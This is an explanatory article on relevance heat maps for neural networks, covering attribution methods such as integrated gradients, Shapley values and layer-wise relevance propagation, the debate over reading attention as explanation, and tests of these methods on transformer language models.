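# Relevance heat maps for text, DNA and 3D molecules: how they work and how far they can be trusted

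## What a relevance heat map is and what changes when the input is not an image

A relevance heat map colours each part of a neural network's input by how much that part contributed to one of the network's outputs. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting internal weights, often billions of them, and people can't tell from the weights why it gave a particular answer. Heat maps partially explain one answer at a time. They became familiar through photographs, where they colour the pixels that contributed to a label such as "dog". Researchers now also make them for the words that a language model reads, the letters of a DNA sequence and the atoms of a molecule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual colour convention, in which red marks the parts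 that raised the output and blue marks the parts that lowered it.

A relevance heat map shows a list of numbers as colours. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a network $f$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, which is a second input that stands for the absence of information. The attribution is a list of $n$ scores, one for each $x_i$, giving its contribution to $f(x)$ relative to the baseline. An attribution method is any procedure that computes such a list, and the score of part $i$ is its relevance, $R_i$.

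The output in this definition is a single number. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes has a thousand outputs, and the maps for "dog" and "cat" can differ considerably on the same photograph. A heat map shows how much each part of the input contributed to one of those outputs. It describes the model and is not direct evidence about dogs, genes or drugs. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) found applied papers that interpret a score as a cause in the outside world, or as the amount the prediction would change if the input rose by one unit. Both interpretations require further assumptions.

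The trouble is the word "contribute", which has several reasonable meanings. Each of the main attribution methods picks one.

### Five ways to compute the scores

Gradient times input starts from the slope of the output. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly, and the method multiplies it by the value of the input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

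Ancona and colleagues use two investments to explain the effect of multiplying a gradient by its input. Suppose the capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are how much one more dollar in each investment would add to the final capital, which helps the investor decide where to put the next dollar. Multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives the contribution of the money already there, which is 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars for $x_1$ and only 10,000 for $x_2$.

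The method takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network yields every gradient. But it can mislead because it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is a common building block of networks that returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the method assigns the only input no relevance, even though increasing that input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

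Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by walking in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averaging the gradients met on the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over half the path and 0 over the rest, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a relevance of 1, which equals the rise in the output. Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, which means the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of that difference, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off.

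Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces one part of the input with its baseline value, runs the network again and records the drop:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i')$$

This is the easiest method to explain, and it takes one run of the network per part. (Geneticists use a related method, in silico mutagenesis, which swaps DNA letters instead of blanking them.) It fails when two parts are redundant. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a "positive" verdict, removing just one changes nothing, so both words score zero.

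Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine starting from the baseline and switching the parts of the input on in random order. Each part gets credit for the change in output at the moment it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ for the output when only the parts in a set $S$ have their real values and the rest sit at the baseline. Then

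$$R_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ arrive before part $i$. In the review with two redundant words, each word arrives before the other half the time, so they share the credit equally. Shapley values satisfy completeness too. Computing them exactly is slow because $n$ parts have $2^n$ subsets. A sentence of only 20 words has more than a million, so for longer inputs researchers estimate the average from a sample.

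Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works differently from the other four, because it uses the internal structure of the network. A network consists of layers of units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer below. LRP sets the relevance of the output unit equal to the output itself and then passes it down, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, write the basic rule as

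$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

Here $k$ is a unit in the upper layer, $j$ is a unit in the layer below, and $z_{jk}$ is the amount that $j$ contributed to $k$. In the simplest case, $z_{jk}$ is the activation of $j$ times the weight connecting the two units. Each upper unit splits its relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer.

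Two tiny networks from the appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues show how the rule works and a drawback of its dependence on internal structure. Both take the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$ and produce the output 1. Network A computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. Its output unit receives 3 from the $x_1$ side and −1 from the $x_2$ side, which sum to 2, so the relevance of 1 splits into 3/2 and −1/2. Network B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. Its output unit receives 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the split is 2 and −1. The splits differ even though A and B return the same output for every input and differ only in where they subtract the constant 1. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

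Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a defect of LRP, since two training runs could produce networks that compute the same function in different ways and get different maps. But if the constant also takes its share of the relevance, the rule gives 3 and −1 in both networks, which is gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues proved that this equality holds for every network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, using a common variant of the rule that adds a small number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

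### Why the methods disagree

A function of three inputs is enough to set the other four methods against each other:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 x_2 + 0.5\,x_3$$

Let the input be (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). The output is 1.5 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so a complete attribution must add up to 1.5. (LRP sits this one out: its basic rule covers weighted sums, and a product of two inputs needs a rule of its own, a problem that returns in force with the transformers behind today's language models.)

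For gradient times input, the slopes at (1, 1, 1) are $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 1$ and 0.5, and the inputs are all 1, so the scores equal the slopes. For occlusion, setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero makes the product zero and lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, a drop of 1, while setting $x_3$ to zero lowers it by 0.5. Integrated gradients averages the slopes over the points $(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The slope for $x_1$ is $\alpha$, so its average is one half. For the Shapley value, $x_1$ contributes 0 if it is added before $x_2$ and 1 if it is added after, which also averages to one half.

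| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All four methods give $x_3$ the same credit, because it acts alone. They differ on the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Neither of these inputs has any effect without the other, so there is no fact about how much of the product belongs to $x_1$. Gradient times input and occlusion give each of the two full credit, which counts the product twice, so their heat maps colour $x_1$ twice as strongly as $x_3$. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit, so their heat maps colour all three inputs the same. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes the same distinction for networks in general, and lists gradient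 times input, the $\epsilon$ version of LRP and occlusion among the methods that do not handle interactions between inputs properly.

There can be more than one fair way to divide credit that satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of it to $x_1$, the smaller input that limits the result, while Shapley values assign one half to each input. They call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to meet certain reasonable requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) later proved uniqueness under four different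 lists of requirements, but each proof justifies the method only to someone who accepts every requirement on its list.

The baseline matters as much as the method. In a variation on an example by Sarpong and Commey, the function and input stay the same but the baseline moves to (1, 0, 0). Integrated gradients then gives (0, 1, 0.5). The sum is still 1.5, but $x_1$ has no relevance because it no longer differs from the baseline. Both maps are correct, but the first shows the effect of adding all three inputs, while the second shows the effect of adding $x_2$ and $x_3$ when $x_1$ is already present.

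These disagreements vanish completely only for a linear function, where each input acts independently of the others. Ancona and colleagues studied a very shallow network that rated film reviews, in which each word contributed almost independently of its context, and all the methods gave practically the same scores. The methods rarely agree this closely on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

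### Words, DNA letters and atoms

So far we have treated an input as a list of numbers that can change gradually. This works for pixels, since a photograph is still a photograph if one pixel gets one percent brighter. But there is no way to make the word "good" one percent different, and a DNA letter can only be A, C, G or T.

Networks get around this by turning each symbol into numbers. A language model looks up a vector, often with thousands of entries, for each token (a word or word fragment). A DNA network typically reads each letter as four numbers, a single 1 and three 0s. Gradients can be computed with respect to these numbers, so the formulas still work, but the user then has to combine the scores for a token's many entries into one colour, and the choice of method affects the map. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses the length of a word's gradient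 vector as its plain gradient score. This length is never negative, so it cannot show that a word lowered the output. Adding up the signed scores of the entries keeps that information.

But most of the points used in the formulas don't correspond to any real input. The point halfway between the codes for A and C is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which isn't a DNA letter, and the point halfway between two word vectors usually isn't a word. Integrated gradients evaluates the network all along such paths, at inputs unlike any it was trained on. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant that bends the path to account for the discreteness of word vectors.

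Choosing the baseline is harder still. For a photograph, a black image is a real input in which a person sees nothing. But the formula for integrated gradients contains the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, which is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat score zero even if the network recognises the cat by its blackness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace each word with a vector of zeros. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zero length represents a word with no importance. The 2025 study of semantic markers lists three other candidates: the vector of the token that hides a word during training, the vector of the padding token that fills up short texts, and the mean of all the word vectors. None of them is obviously the right choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work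 by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero baseline to a mean baseline could flip the sign of the scores for most parts of the input, which would turn red into blue on a heat map.

According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is trustworthy only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the method uses. Ordinary language models have seldom been trained on text made of zeros. Occlusion has the same problem, since a sentence with a word removed may be ungrammatical, and a molecule with an atom removed may no longer be a molecule. Esders and colleagues point out that integrated gradients on molecules requires a sensible path from a reference molecule to the one under study, and that such a path may be unknown, or there may be several. They chose LRP partly because it needs neither a baseline nor a path.

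Meaning can also lie in combinations. "Not bad" is praise, although neither word is praise on its own. In DNA, a motif is a short pattern that a particular protein tends to bind, and some motifs have parts. The motif for the protein REST consists of two half-patterns that must appear in a certain order at a certain spacing, as in the test data for *BaGGLS*, a statistical tool for finding interactions in biological data. Such a pair behaves much like the product $x_1 x_2$. A map with one colour per letter cannot show this, because two red patches look the same whether either would have been enough or both were necessary. In molecules, nearly everything interesting depends on interactions between atoms, so some chemists assign relevance to whole walks, the chains of atoms through which a signal travelled in the network.

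Heat maps of images are easier to check than heat maps of DNA. Anyone can see that a map highlighted the lawn in a photo and missed the dog, but almost nobody can look at 500 letters of DNA and see that a map missed the place where a transcription factor, a protein that helps to switch genes on or off, binds. *DNAvisualization.org*, which presents a web tool that draws DNA as curves, describes raw sequences as "almost completely unintelligible to humans".

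### Faithfulness and plausibility

Losing the ability to check a heat map by eye matters less than it seems, because that check tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what the model did. A map that highlights the dog in a photo is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network actually recognised the lawn. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this may be the worst case in a setting with legal consequences, since nothing about the map looks suspicious.

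A map can also look wrong because the model is wrong, and editing the map to look plausible would hide the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to tell what kind of answer a question calls for. Their maps sensibly coloured "how many" in questions about numbers, but in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" came out as a trigger for a yes-or-no answer, which no person would give as a reason. In another test, on a network that predicted whether molecules act on a given protein, several atoms received identical relevance although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design that made it treat those atoms alike.

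Sharpness is also a poor guide to how faithful a map is. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (2026) compares two ways of making maps for a network that reads hand signs from photographs. One produced compact maps that fitted the fingers closely, and the other produced broad patches over the whole hand and a little beyond. When the researchers showed the network only the region the compact maps highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4 percent on average. The network had been using the whole hand, so the blurrier maps were more faithful.

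Researchers can check a heat map in several ways without judging it by eye. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scored parts of an input and measure how fast the output changes. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) describes this test, and the reverse test of adding parts back, as a frequent way to assess heat maps. Researchers can also plant a rule in artificial data, so that they know which parts determine the label, and see whether the map highlights those parts. In the simulated DNA of *seqgra*, for example, they know this for each position. Finally, they can compare the map with laboratory measurements, such as where on the DNA a protein binds.

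Each of these tests has a weakness. A deletion can lower the output merely because the damaged input is unlike the data the network was trained on, an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. A network may solve a task with a planted rule without using that rule, in which case a faithful map should not show it. Agreement with laboratory results is, strictly speaking, evidence of plausibility, judged by expert knowledge instead of a layperson's impression. If the map and the experiment differ, either the map or the model may be wrong.

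Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures conflict, for example, when a map of the review with "superb" and "wonderful" highlights only "superb". If we delete every other word, the verdict stays positive, so the map passes a test of whether the highlighted part is enough. If we delete only "superb", the verdict also stays positive, so the map fails a test of whether the model depended on that word.

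## Tracing a language model's choice of verb back to words

A heat map of a sentence is easier to test when we know beforehand which word should matter, and grammar sometimes tells us. After "The officers that love the skater", the next word can be "smile" but not "smiles", because the subject, "officers", is plural. The nearer noun, "skater", is singular and would take "smiles". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to test attribution methods. A language model chooses between the two verb forms, an attribution method maps how relevant each word was to the choice, and the researchers check how much of the relevance fell on the subject.

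The study used about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each had one to four nouns between the subject and the verb that were singular if the subject was plural, and vice versa. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, marked the subject. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, which predict each word from the words before it, received the sentence up to the verb. BERT, an older kind of model that fills in a hidden word, also received the part after the verb.

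The parser makes some mistakes, and mistakes in the answer key can affect scores more than the choice of method does. An earlier version of the test, by Ferrando and colleagues, took the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to a different verb. The ALTI-Logit method scored about 0.60 on the small GPT-2 model with that key, while Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with the corrected key.

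### Why the map explains a difference between two scores

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Most of what raises the logit of "smile" also raises the logit of "smiles", because the sentence needs a verb at this point and smiling fits with talk of love. A heat map of the logit of "smile" alone would therefore mix these shared influences with the one being tested.

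So Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the two logits. If a word adds 2 to both, it adds nothing to the difference and drops out of the map. The difference also has a direct meaning in terms of probabilities, because the sum in the softmax cancels:

$$z_{\text{smile}} - z_{\text{smiles}} = \log \frac{p(\text{smile})}{p(\text{smiles})}$$

In such a map, red marks words that pushed the model towards "smile", and blue marks words that pushed it towards "smiles". Even a word that is essential to the sentence can have no colour.

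### Attention, and the dispute over reading it

GPT-2, Llama and BERT are all transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Tokens exchange information through a step called attention. Each token's vector yields three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d_k$ for the length of a key, this is

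$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

In the example, the query at "skater", the last token before the verb, may match the key at "officers". If it does, the value at "officers" contributes to the vector the model uses to predict the verb. After attention, a small network called a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately.

The weights in $A$ are positive and add up to one for each query, so they look like a heat map. Many researchers used them as one until 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace disputed this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Most of the models in that dispute were simpler than transformers, with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word.

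Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) describe Jain and Wallace's experiments in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving out each word. Those two measures agreed well with each other, but attention did not agree strongly with either. Next they took trained models and either shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. In one film review containing "brilliant and moving performances", the altered weights put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, and the model still rated the review positive with a score above 0.998. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights give the same answer, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

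Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the comparison with other measures but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights and adjusted them separately for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so, unsurprisingly, many sets of 179 weights produce that number. They also argued that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one.

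In their own experiments, they first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two sets of news articles, models with equal weights on every word did almost as well as models with learned weights (on one set, 0.960 against 0.964, where 1 is perfect), so altering the weights can't prove much about such a task. They also retrained models from eight different random starting points to see how much attention varies when no one is deliberately changing it. For one class of hospital records, it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's altered weights no longer looked unusual.

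In a further experiment, the researchers trained a simple network that looks at each word without its neighbours, using the recurrent model's attention weights to fix how much each word counted. It scored 0.905 on film reviews, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own weights and 0.863 when all words counted equally. So the attention weights held information about which words were important, and a different model could use it. This does not show that the original model's answer depended on those words in those proportions.

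Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. This was harder than adjusting weights one text at a time, but it worked. The film-review model kept its accuracy with clearly different attention. But its weights were poor guides for the simple network, which scored only 0.700 with them. The retrained models' weights were also poor guides on two of the other three datasets. The exception was a set of medical records in which a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

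The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should caution anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation. Other researchers tried to make attention more faithful, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, such as accounting for the size of the value vectors. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

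Their point is stronger for transformers. The small GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so one sentence produces 144 sets of attention weights, none of which covers the feed-forward blocks. The weights are also the same whether one asks about "smile" or "smiles", so they can't explain a difference between the two. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from models told not to use a certain word. In the situations where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, which does not directly show what information the model used.

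### Carrying relevance back through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation can include the whole network and start from any output, such as the difference between two logits. Its basic rule splits a unit's relevance among the contributions that were summed to produce it, but three operations in a transformer are not sums. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a rule for each.

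Their general approach is to replace an operation $f$ by a straight-line approximation around a reference point. If $J_{ji}$ is the slope of output $j$ with respect to input $i$, then

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + b_j$$

where $b_j$ is whatever the inputs don't account for. Input $i$ receives the share $J_{ji}x_i / f_j(x)$ of the relevance of output $j$, and $b_j$ keeps the rest. For a weighted sum, this is the basic rule again. For a function with one input and one output, such as ReLU, the single input simply takes all the relevance.

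If all $N$ inputs to a softmax are zero, each output is still $1/N$, so it makes little sense to credit the inputs with the whole output. Earlier versions of LRP did so to keep the total relevance constant. That can give relevance to an input whose value is zero, and the rule for the layer below then divides by that zero plus a tiny stabilising number. On a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues found that the two older rules produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$ and maps that looked like random noise. Their own rule kept the scores between −4 and 4.

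Their rule lets $b_j$ keep its share. The slope of softmax output $s_j$ is $s_j(1-s_j)$ with respect to its own input and $-s_j s_i$ with respect to any other input $i$. Putting these slopes into the general formula gives

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

The softmax turns two inputs, 2 and 0, into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives $2 \times (1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and the second receives 0. The other 0.76 stays with $b$ and is not assigned to any word. So the scores in an AttnLRP map may not add up to the output, even though LRP was originally attractive because it kept the total constant.

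Another awkward property of the rule is that raising both inputs by 1, to 3 and 1, changes the relevances to 0.36 and −0.12 even though the attention weights are unchanged. This is a small example of the dependence on internal structure that Sundararajan and colleagues criticised in LRP.

**Products.** Attention multiplies weights by values, and before that queries by keys. If one applies the basic rule to each factor while holding the other fixed, both factors receive full credit and the relevance doubles, as it did with gradient times input on $x_1x_2$. AttnLRP gives half to each. For the weight $A_{ji}$ that token $j$ places on token $i$, the rule sums over the entries $p$ of the value vector:

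$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \epsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, but a different baseline can give a different split that is also fair. Suppose an attention weight of 0.9 multiplies a value of 2, giving 1.8. With a baseline of zero for both, each factor gets 0.9. But softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, and attention spread evenly over ten tokens gives each a weight of 0.1. With 0.1 as the baseline for the weight and zero for the value, the Shapley calculation gives 0.8 to the weight and 1.0 to the value.

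A third option gives all the relevance to the value. Ali and colleagues chose this in 2022, in an earlier version of LRP for transformers that treats attention weights as constants. This option avoids the softmax problem because no relevance reaches the softmax. However, the map then shows what the model copied from each word but not why it attended to that word. If "that" helped the model find "officers" as the subject by changing a query or a key, "that" gets no credit for it on the map. All three ways of dividing the 1.8 preserve the total, so the total can't be used to choose between them.

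Transformers repeatedly normalise their vectors by dividing each entry by a measure of the spread of all the entries. Doubling every entry before this step has almost no effect on the result. A straight-line approximation at the actual input therefore assigns almost no relevance to the entries, and more than 99 percent goes to the constant term $b$. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, as Ali and colleagues had already done, so the relevance passes through the division unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues show that the same rule follows from making the approximation at zero instead of at the actual input, so their justification depends on the choice of reference point.

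Both versions of LRP are easier to program than they sound, because Arras and colleagues proved that they can be computed as gradient times input if the software treats certain quantities as constants when it calculates gradients. For the equal split, they write a product as the sum of two halves and treat one half as a constant. The model's output doesn't change, but the gradient halves, and so does the relevance of each factor. Their program ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original.

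### How AttnLRP did in its first tests

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, using deletion curves, which a later section examines. They replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area means that the map better separated important tokens from unimportant ones.

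On film reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, the version by Ali and colleagues 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12. Random rankings scored about zero. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace them back to the input, scored −0.64, which is worse than random. Rollout did much better when the researchers weighted the attention by gradients. This hybrid scored 1.61 on the reviews. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, it scored 9.79, fairly close to AttnLRP's 10.93.

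The comparison may have understated how well integrated gradients can perform. The researchers used the software's default of 20 steps, which is the low end of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for networks much shallower than a transformer.

In a second test, the models answered questions about a passage, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scored token was in the correct answer. For Mixtral, a large model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, it was 96 percent of the time with AttnLRP and 50 percent with the version by Ali and colleagues. For Flan-T5-XL, which has a more standard design, the rates were 94 and 91 percent. Achtibat and colleagues consider this a test of plausibility, because a model can legitimately use words outside the answer to find it.

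### Did the maps find the subject?

Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, who co-wrote the AttnLRP paper, also worked on the agreement test. The test compared AttnLRP with the LRP version by Ali and colleagues ("LRP" in the table), ALTI-Logit and two gradient methods. ALTI-Logit also treats attention weights as constants, and it does not follow relevance back through the feed-forward blocks. The "gradient" method uses only the size of each token's gradient. Arras and colleagues left out integrated gradients because it has settings, such as the baseline, that a user cannot tune without an answer key.

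The table gives the share of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the subject. It counts only the 92 to 97 percent of sentences in which the model chose the right verb form.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
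| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Random scores do quite well on GPT-2 and Llama because half of the inputs have at most eight or nine tokens. Compared with random scores, gradient times input is close to useless on both families, and it does slightly worse than chance on the small GPT-2. The plain gradient works on BERT but barely beats chance on Llama.

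No method was best on every model. AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on both GPT-2 models it did worse than ALTI-Logit and the older LRP. The two LRP versions differ only in how they treat attention weights. When a weight is multiplied by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the product's relevance to each, while the older LRP gives it all to the value. AttnLRP found the subject more often on BERT and Llama, and the older LRP did on GPT-2, so the test doesn't settle which rule is better. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar parts. A user therefore can't assume that the best method for one model will also be best for a new one.

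The test also measured how much of the positive relevance, shown in red, fell on the subject. The highest share was about 41 percent, for LRP on the larger GPT-2, compared with 15 percent for random scores.

The maps may be unfaithful, or the test may count some faithful maps as wrong. In "The officers that love the skater", the verb "love" is plural too, so a model could choose the correct form "smile" based on "love" without using "officers". A faithful map would then colour "love" red, which would be an error according to the answer key. This weakens the test as a measure of faithfulness, though it is hard to see how it would favour AttnLRP on one family of models and ALTI-Logit on another.

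Another of the test's measures failed. It counted the subject as correct if its relevance was positive, and any other token as correct if its relevance was zero or negative. Random scores got 0.50, and nearly every method did worse, including those that were best at finding the subject. Arras and colleagues concluded that the assumption behind the measure was wrong. A faint red on a minor word is not a mistake, so readers of a heat map have little reason to care whether a pale word is slightly red or slightly blue.

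### From rules for layers to rules for operations

AttnLRP's software needed a specially adapted copy of each model, so every new design meant more programming. In December 2025, *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) introduced DynamicLRP, which applies its rules to elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products. New designs mostly rearrange the same operations, and Lee and Millan Arias wrote rules for 47 of them. Software for neural networks already records each calculation as a graph of these operations in order to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP sends relevance back along that graph.

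The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. For an addition, $c = a + b$, the gradient with respect to each input is 1 whatever the numbers are, so the software discards $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to split the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore uses a placeholder called a promise. The program postpones the split and keeps moving down the graph until it finds a stored value from which it can recompute the missing number. It then completes the split and passes the relevance down the path it has already explored. Sometimes two such searches block each other, typically where a transformer adds a layer's input back to its output, and the program has to depart from its usual order to continue.

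Lee and Millan Arias checked 15 models for text, images and sound, and their rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in them. This shows that DynamicLRP can run on these models, but not that its maps are right. They tested the maps on four models. On a question-answering task, the highest-scored token was within the model's answer in 97.5 percent of cases for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and 98.6 percent for Flan-T5-large. It was within the correct answer in 93.7 and 95.1 percent of cases, respectively. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a deletion test and ran faster, but used more memory.

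The method automates the bookkeeping but leaves the choice of rules open. In their example of addition, Lee and Millan Arias divide relevance in proportion to absolute values. For $3 + (-1) = 2$, that gives 3/4 of the relevance to the first number and 1/4 to the second. The basic rule gives 3/2 and −1/2, so the −1 counts as helping under the first rule and hurting under the basic one.

Researchers have also used AttnLRP to change what models do. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) studied models that answer questions about images or sound and sometimes describe things that aren't there. They added up the relevance of the text tokens and, separately, of the image or sound tokens, and found that text dominated, often most strongly when the answer was wrong. They then adjusted the keys and values at each step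 of the answer to move relevance towards the image or sound. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.8 to 87.9 percent on questions about whether certain objects were in a picture. When the model wrote captions, it invented fewer objects but also mentioned slightly fewer of the real ones. The improvement is evidence that the totals track something the model uses, but it doesn't show that any single token's score is correct.

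### Which words mattered, but not how

Even a perfectly faithful map of the input shows only which words mattered, not what the model did with them. Suppose the map of the example colours only "officers". The model may have worked out that "officers" is the subject of the missing verb, or it may have followed a cruder rule, such as matching the verb to the first noun in the sentence. Both would give the same map here, but they would lead to different verbs after "Near the officers the skater", where the first noun is not the subject.

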